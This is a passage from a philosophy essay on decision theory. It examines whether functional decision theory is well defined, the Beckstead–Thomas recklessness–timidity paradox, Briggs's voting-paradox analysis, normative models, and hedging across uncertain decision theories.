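That conclusion is too quick, since Schwarz had already suggested another way to start. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility, not a mathematical falsehood. We can then trace what being that kind of person *causes*. If the predictor examined her, being that kind of person causes the prediction, so she should take one box. It doesn't cause the lesion or the gene, so she should smoke, and she should take both boxes from a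 predictor who tests for the gene. It also doesn't cause her twin to be the same kind of person, so she should defect against the twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This reading is definite and differs from EDT, but it isn't the theory FDT's supporters want, because they think she should cooperate with the twin.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers a case where the gene test and a simulation are both 99.9% accurate and are wrong about the same people. The two methods always give the same prediction, but Bentham's Bulldog claims that FDT recommends taking two boxes if the predictor used the gene and one if she used the simulation. A defender can answer that a simulation that matches the gene even when the person's choice doesn't is tracking the gene, so FDT recommends two boxes either way. Both derivations look reasonable, which suggests that FDT's definition doesn't settle the case.

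### Judging clear cases without a full theory

Levinstein and Soares grant that FDT needs a full theory of impossible suppositions or of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has one. But they say that the right suppositions are clear in all the cases they discuss. They argue that, whatever the correct theory turns out to be, copies of one function will move in "lock-step", so if one copy gave a different output for some input, the others would too.

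In the problem called Death in Damascus, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. She values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. If Death made his prediction by running a copy of her decision procedure, he will be wherever it sends her, so she dies either way. Fleeing is then worth −$1 and staying $0, so under the theory she should stay.

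Causal decision theory (CDT) is arguably less definite here. If the agent is sure she will stay, fleeing looks better, and vice versa. On Joyce's approach, her beliefs settle at a 50.05% probability of staying, and she may then do either. Levinstein and Soares report that on Arntzenius's view, CDT ultimately tells her only what to believe, not what to do.

This is a good reply about exact copies. But Levinstein and Soares also want an imperfect approximation of the agent to vary with her procedure. Lock-step doesn't help there, because an approximation is a different function. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* treats impossible outputs and algorithmic similarity as two unsolved problems. The commenter says that solving only the first would produce a theory that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code.

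Another reply is that critics are targeting the wrong theory. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski wrote that he understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He offered *updateless decision theory* as a more concrete member of the family. Its followers choose a policy, which is a plan for responding to each possible observation. They pick the one with the highest expected value by the probabilities they started with. Demski said that this makes perfect sense in games with one player and is enough for much of what MacAskill discusses, but he admitted that it doesn't settle games with several players or uncertainty about logic. Those cases seem to require the impossible suppositions, which updateless decision theory avoids mainly by leaving such cases out.

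### Is CDT any better defined?

Defenders of FDT also point out that CDT has undefined terms. Levinstein and Soares write the two theories in nearly the same way, summing over states *s*:

CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given do(act = *a*)) × *u*(*a* and *s*)

FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given do(procedure outputs *a*)) × *u*(*a* and *s*)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. We take a diagram with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it, set one item to a chosen value, follow the arrows that lead away from it, and leave everything else unchanged. Both formulas are equally definite once we have the diagram. This also avoids the round square in the box, because the agent follows arrows instead of accepting whatever she can logically derive. However, FDT still doesn't define which arrows lead away from the procedure.

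But versions of CDT that use causal graphs also need someone to draw the arrows. Other versions ask what would happen in the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, and "closest" is not very precise. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) uses a more concrete, "computationally grounded" semantics instead of leaving the similarity between worlds abstract. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines CDT and EDT unambiguously using structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others. These papers suggest that people who study causation also see a need to clarify these ideas.

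Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT requires people to suppose the impossible, because a causal decision theorist imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine a person whose decision function outputs one-boxing, and there could easily be such a person. Bentham's Bulldog adds that FDT can't reach any verdict without its undefined suppositions.

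Causal arrows are also easier to check. We can have people take one box or both at random and see whether this changes what is already inside. A defender of FDT might propose a similar experiment on programs, but its result would depend on when we intervened. If we copy a program onto two machines and then rewrite one copy, the other is unaffected, but if we rewrite the program before copying it, both machines run the new version. A causal decision theorist will say that making a choice is like rewriting one copy, and a follower of FDT will say that it is like rewriting the original. We can't use the experiment to decide which of them is right. So we can't excuse FDT's undefined terms by pointing to CDT's, though CDT does show that a theory can be useful before anyone has defined all of its terms.

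### Attempts to fill the gap

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog from July 2026, concedes that FDT as stated relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined idea of sameness. It drops both. A pragmatic agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own procedure once she relabels their inputs and outputs. If *f* is her procedure, *g* is the other process and φ is the relabelling, they match when

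*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for the inputs *x* that matter. MacAskill's calculators match in this sense whatever the minus sign means. The agent acts on a match only if she expects to do better than by following CDT, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.

Suppose she would otherwise think the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. Taking both boxes is then worth $501,000. If *q* is her probability that the predictor's simulation matches her, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $500,000, which is more than $501,000 whenever *q* is above 0.2%.

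She can check for a match by giving both processes many inputs and looking for one that produces different outputs. A good simulation passes this test, but a gene fails because it doesn't respond to inputs. The test answers the dilemma because agreement over many inputs is more than a correlation between two final choices. It also deals with the example of the US economy, because nobody has proposed a match with the economy that an agent could find and use.

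But the post accepts that two agents may rightly choose differently in the same problem because one is better at finding matches. It also says the agent will fall back on CDT when others try to extort something from her by predicting her choices, but the procedure has no step for deciding when to do that.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* keeps the impossible suppositions and tries to use them. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing leads to a contradiction, while supposing that it recommends one-boxing doesn't. So we could discard every supposition that leads to a contradiction and keep the act that remains. The essay calls this idea speculative and says that FDT has no axioms from which to derive the contradictions. A more basic problem is that FDT selects an act by comparing what would happen under each output, so it must make that comparison before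 there is a recommendation to contradict. The method could therefore only confirm an answer that FDT had already reached.

### Unfinished or empty?

A theory with undefined terms may still have definite implications. To find them, we can list what its supporters have committed themselves to, then consider every way of defining the undefined terms that fits those commitments. If all of these definitions lead to the same verdict on a case, that verdict follows from the theory. The theory is empty if this never happens, or if a better-defined theory already gives all the same verdicts. If some of its verdicts are definite and new, it is only unfinished. To prevent supporters from adjusting their definitions to each case, we can give the commitments and the case to people who don't know the desired answer, and see whether they reach the same verdict.

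FDT's supporters are committed to the lock-step rule, and apparently to the rule that supposing a different output changes only the copies and whatever depends on them. Suppose the agent in the transparent-boxes problem is a computer program. The predictor ran a copy of the program on the same kind of machine, showed it a full box, and put in the million if and only if the copy took only that box. The agent now sees the million. If its procedure output "both", the copy would also have taken both, and the agent would get only $1,000. If it output "one", the agent would get $1,000,000. FDT therefore recommends taking one box, while CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

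FDT gives a definite answer in some cases, so Bentham's Bulldog is wrong to say that it never does. But it leaves a very wide range of cases unsettled. In the usual description of Newcomb's problem, the case most often used to introduce FDT, we know only that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given only that, FDT recommends taking one box under some definitions of similarity and two under others.

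Ngo said much the same of expected utility theory, which he thought was well defined only in a few artificial settings. The Allais problem is one of these, since no assignment of utilities to money permits choosing both A and D. But we can't infer that an advanced AI system will gather resources or resist interference unless we restrict what its utility may depend on.

Yudkowsky could make the theory more definite by adding that the system's preferences concern only the state of the world after it finishes acting. Such a system should never pass up a surer way of reaching the state it most prefers merely out of habit. This assumption isn't part of expected utility theory and would need its own evidence, but anyone can state it in a sentence and test it on existing systems. A follower of FDT who meets an imperfect predictor needs a rule for how closely the predictor's procedure must resemble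 her own. *Pragmatic FDT* offers a way to look for such a resemblance, but how close it must be still depends on what the agent can find and use.

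## Choosing when every theory has a serious objection

Someone may yet define FDT's missing terms, but some other faults can't be fixed, because certain attractive requirements on a decision theory conflict and every possible theory violates at least one of them. So an objection can be correct without telling us which theory to use.

### A thousand tempting trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove a result of this kind in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their opening example, a devil offers a series of trades to someone who is about to die and holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. In a version with slightly larger risks, each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 1%.

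| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 37% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.004% |

Each trade looks good, since it seems overcautious to refuse ten times as much life to avoid such a small extra risk. But someone who accepts all 1,000 trades has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

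Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness.** Take any finite prize, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny. Some other finite prize is so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the first prize for certain.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, is enough to justify a slight fall in its probability. This remains true however strictly we define "slight".
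- **Non-transitivity.** Sometimes A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a ticket that is certain to win a given prize. If a theory is not timid, we can always make up for a slight cut in probability by enlarging the prize enough. A finite number of slight cuts will take the probability as close to zero as we like. Each ticket is better than the one before, so if the theory is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

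Expected utility theory can be reckless or timid, depending on the utility function. If utility equals years of happy life, every trade multiplies expected utility by 9.9, so the agent should take all 1,000. Suppose instead that *x* years have a utility of *x*/(*x* + 100), which never reaches 1. The agent then accepts four trades, which give her a 96.06% chance of 10,000 years, with an expected utility of 0.9511. She refuses the fifth because it would cut the probability to just under 95.10%, which would keep its expected utility below 0.9510 however many years the devil offered.

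Lara Buchak's theory allows for extra caution but has the same problem. With her function *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equal to years, each trade still multiplies the ticket's value by about 9.8, so even this cautious agent accepts all 1,000 trades.

### What each property costs

Timidity has surprising consequences, though it may seem the easiest option to accept. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of starting a machine that will save 1,000 people. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however vast. Now suppose we change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That seems much better. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions,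 so we have a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number. The timid theory must therefore imply that at least one of the changes didn't make things better, or else violate transitivity.

If timidity comes from an upper limit on value, how much good we do can also depend, strangely, on distant events we cannot affect. A great many happy lives in a remote galaxy might already bring the universe close to the limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value.

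Ignoring very small probabilities, say those below one in 100,000, does little to avoid recklessness. As long as value has no upper limit, someone who ignores them would still give up any certain prize for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one.

Recklessness conflicts with principles about dominance. Consider a gamble with a one-half chance of 2 units of utility, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any of its prizes. Whatever a player wins, she will therefore want to swap it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility. Anyone who accepts such a theory must therefore reject either transitivity or the principle that an option is at least as good as another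 if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Given similarly weak assumptions, reckless agents also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a magnificent but finite utopia, and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead, and keep looking until they are completely certain that it doesn't exist.

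The remaining option is non-transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to accept it, but they call greater confidence in it a fair reaction, since they raise new problems only for the other two options. However, the coffee dealer can money-pump an agent with circular preferences.

### Letting future selves vote

Such conflicts also arise without tiny probabilities. In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), R. A. Briggs compares EDT, CDT and Wedgwood's benchmark theory, and argues that no decision theory can meet two plausible conditions in every case where an act is evidence about the state. Briggs treats a decision as an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves after choosing. They want the same things but have different beliefs, because each has learned something from a different act.

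We can see how such a conflict arises by constructing a simple case. Suppose a predictor who is almost always right has guessed which of three boxes you will take, and filled them accordingly:

| Prediction | Red box | Blue box | Green box |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take red | $100 | nothing | $200 |
| You take blue | $200 | $100 | nothing |
| You take green | nothing | $200 | $100 |

Here are two conditions that a theory might be expected to meet:

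- **Agreement.** If you would think one act better than another whichever of the two you had just chosen, then it is better.
- **No circles.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C is not better than A.

If you take red, you will think red better than blue, because you will be nearly sure that the predictor expected red. If you take blue, you will still think red better, because you will expect to find $200 in the red box. By Agreement, red is therefore better than blue. By the same reasoning, blue is better than green and green is better than red, so the ranking is circular.

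This is the structure of the best-known voting paradox. The three future selves rank the boxes green-red-blue, red-blue-green and blue-green-red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's much more general proof that no method of combining the preferences of two or more people over three or more alternatives satisfies five seemingly plausible axioms.

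Knowing how strong the preferences are resolves some voting paradoxes but not this conflict. When we add up what the three selves expect from each box, the totals are equal, whereas Agreement requires red to beat blue. EDT also rates the boxes as equal. CDT may rank one above another, depending on what you now believe about the prediction, but its ranking can't be circular, so it must also violate Agreement somewhere. The conflict disappears when an act is no evidence about the state, as with the umbrella and the rain, because all the future selves then have the same beliefs.

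### What this does to an objection

A critic might say that a theory is absurd if it recommends swapping a guaranteed year of life for a 0.004% chance of a longer life. The defender can answer that every transitive alternative is timid. The critic may still be right that the advice is absurd, but this objection alone doesn't show that we should change theories, because any replacement will have a serious fault too.

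People who demand a rival theory therefore have a point in these cases, but the critic doesn't have to build one. Beckstead and Thomas's theorem already shows what the alternatives must be like, so the critic can argue that timidity is easier to accept than recklessness without working out a timid theory in detail.

An impossibility result shows that no theory can meet all of our requirements, so it counts equally against every theory. It doesn't favour the theory in use, whereas a failed search for alternatives sometimes does. It also doesn't answer most undercutting objections. If Yudkowsky has not shown that capable AI will maximise expected utility, it doesn't help his argument that other ways of choosing are also open to criticism.

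We still have to choose somehow, and philosophers have suggested two ways to do so without first deciding which theory is true.

### Treating decision theories as models

One option is to treat a decision theory as a model. Physicists use a model of gases in which molecules have no size. Nobody thinks molecules really have no size, and we judge the model by how well it serves a purpose within a certain range of conditions. Perhaps we should judge decision theories the same way.

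Titelbaum (2021) says in *Normative Modeling* that all modelling involves a framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability. For expected utility theory, the framework is the formula, the interpretation specifies what counts as an outcome, and the domain is the set of choices we mean to apply the theory to. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, takes a similar view of mathematical theories of how confident one should be. He describes requirements such as transitivity as idealisations that we adopt for normative reasons.

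Idealisations, however, raise a difficulty for a model used to give advice. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, follow the philosopher Mark Colyvan in distinguishing two kinds. A *normative* idealisation describes how people ought to be, even if they aren't. Transitivity is a plausible example. A *descriptive* idealisation is simply false of people, and modellers include it for convenience. Beck and Jahn put continuity in this second group, because nobody's preferences are as finely graded as it requires, and they usually put completeness there too. They ask how a model that misdescribes a person can give her a reason to do anything.

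One answer is that a model works like an argument. From "you ought to live healthily" and "you can't live healthily without exercise", it follows that you ought to exercise. But this argument works only if its second premise is true, and continuity is false. A defender could say continuity is close enough to true. Beck and Jahn reply that what counts as close enough depends on the model's purpose, which is to give correct advice. We would therefore have to know which advice is correct before we could trust the model.

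They tentatively prefer another answer, which starts from judgements about what to do that we have good reason to accept independently of the model. If a model with a few simple assumptions reproduces many of these judgements, it has captured a pattern that we can extend to cases where we are unsure. That gives us some reason, though a fairly weak one, to follow the model in those cases.

One of Beck and Jahn's examples is a 2001 experiment by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues on medical choices. Participants ranked treatments that would give them a fixed number of extra years and treatments that might give them more but might also kill them at once. The researchers first described each participant's answers with a version of prospect theory, then used this to derive an expected utility model meant to show how she *should* have ranked the treatments. According to Beck and Jahn, she has a reason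 to accept the model's ranking only if the model already fits many of her considered judgements. If she has thought hard about Allais's problem and still values certainty for its own sake, she has much less reason to accept it.

This approach makes some objections less urgent. Suppose a health service must choose between programmes that would each save at most 1,000 people. It could value saving *n* people at *n*, which has no upper limit, or at *n*/(1 + *n*/10^12), which stays below 10^12. For 1,000 people, the two values differ by about one part in a billion. The service will almost always make the same choice with either, so it doesn't have to decide whether to be reckless or timid. A critic who wants to change that choice should find a fault that affects the programmes the service is considering.

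One danger is that defenders will shrink a model's domain whenever someone finds a counterexample. They can avoid this by stating the domain in advance and giving a reason for its boundary. A more serious limitation is that two models may agree on all the clear cases and disagree on the one we care about. CDT and EDT agree about umbrellas, insurance and most other everyday choices, but they give different answers when extended to Newcomb's problem. Beck and Jahn leave open what to do when models conflict like this.

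### Spreading confidence over several theories

The other approach is designed for exactly this situation. Someone who isn't sure which decision theory is right can hedge, just as she would if she weren't sure about the weather. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, works out what follows if we take this kind of uncertainty into account, though he motivates the idea only briefly. The simplest version values an act *a* at

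Σ P(theory) × (value of *a* according to that theory), summed over all the theories.

Suppose you are 90% confident in CDT and 10% in EDT when you face Newcomb's problem. According to CDT, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, which is 0.9 × $1,000 = $900 when weighted by your confidence. According to EDT, taking one box is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000, which is 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900 when weighted the same way. You should therefore take one box, even though you think CDT is very probably right. Any confidence in EDT above about 0.1% is enough for this result.

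Nozick noticed that people's verdicts change with the stakes, and MacAskill sharpened his examples. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million children. Taking both boxes for the sake of the gum seems crazy. In the second, the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box holds another wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take only that box. According to EDT, leaving the transparent box behind would gain you only the gum, while according to CDT it would lose a million lives. Taking one box now seems crazy. Neither theory fits both reactions, but both reactions make sense for someone who gives each theory some credence.

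Hedging also changes how we should read counterexamples. In the numerical version of the Psychopath Button, pressing was worth +4.5 to Paul under CDT and −89 under EDT. With 90% confidence in CDT, the weighted stakes are 4.05 for pressing and 8.9 against. Someone that confident in CDT can therefore still agree with Egan that Paul would be foolish to press. If people's intuitions already reflect some hedging, their verdict on Paul is weaker evidence against CDT.

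MacAskill argues that hedging strengthens the case for CDT over EDT, partly because it explains away some intuitions that seemed to favour EDT. But hedging can also lead a believer in CDT to act as EDT recommends, and MacAskill and colleagues (2021) argue in *The evidentialist's wager* that an altruist often should. Suppose you and 1,000 other people who decide exactly as you do each face Newcomb's problem, and all the winnings go to charity. Under CDT, the stakes are still $1,000, because you can't affect the others' choices. Under EDT, your choice is evidence about all 1,001 choices, so the stakes rise to about $980 million. A one-in-900,000 chance that EDT is right is then enough to make one-boxing the better bet.

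Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that even the slightest credence in a reckless theory can make you reckless, which should worry anyone who finds recklessness implausible. Suppose you and all the theories you take seriously rank gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Suppose also that when all those theories rate A at least as good as B, you never prefer B, and you prefer A if any of them rates it better. By Harsanyi's theorem, your utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one of their functions has no upper limit, yours has none either, and you are reckless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could equally be a reason to reject this way of handling uncertainty.

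### Comparing stakes, and uncertainty about uncertainty

The calculation for Newcomb's problem also assumes that a dollar of value under CDT equals a dollar under EDT. An agent's utility function has no fixed unit, so one could multiply all of CDT's values by 1,000 without changing any of its advice. The weighted stakes for taking both boxes would then be $900,000, and the hedger would take both.

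MacAskill has a good reply for these two theories. The theories assign the same values to acts in the many cases where an act is no evidence about anything it doesn't cause, so we can use those cases to set a common scale. This reply is harder to extend to theories that measure something else. Wedgwood's theory scores acts by how far they exceed a benchmark, and another theory might only rank acts without scoring them.

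One could avoid comparing stakes by following the theory one thinks most likely. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue against this rule, which they call "My Favorite Theory", in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. Under this rule, you would risk the million children for a stick of gum if you were 51% confident in CDT. The rule's recommendation also depends on how we count theories. Someone with 40% confidence in EDT and 20% in each of three versions of CDT will follow EDT if we count the versions separately, but CDT if we count them as one.

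If you aren't sure which decision theory is right, you may not be sure how to handle that uncertainty either. Suppose you are 60% confident in following your favourite theory and 40% confident in hedging. You need a rule for combining these two rules. If you hedge between them, you will take one box, because hedging favours it by $97,000 while your favourite theory, CDT, favours two boxes by only $1,000. If you follow the rule you are more confident in, you will take both boxes. You may then doubt whichever rule you used for this step, and so on without end.

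A defender can say that everyone has to stop somewhere, and that it is sensible to stop once further doubts no longer change the choice. But in this example the choice depends on which rule you stop with. Some philosophers avoid the regress by denying that uncertainty about norms affects what you ought to do. On their view, if CDT is correct, you should take both boxes no matter how unsure of it you are.

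Hedging also can't account for a theory that nobody has thought of yet, which matters when critics offer no rival. Suppose you begin 99.95% confident in CDT and 0.05% confident in EDT, so that you narrowly favour taking both boxes, and a good objection then lowers your confidence in CDT to 90%. If the other 10% goes to EDT, you should now take one box. But the objection may give you no reason to think better of EDT, and you might instead conclude that the right theory is still undiscovered. You don't know what value such a theory would assign to either act, so you can't include it in the calculation. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that it would value both acts equally, which you have no reason to believe.
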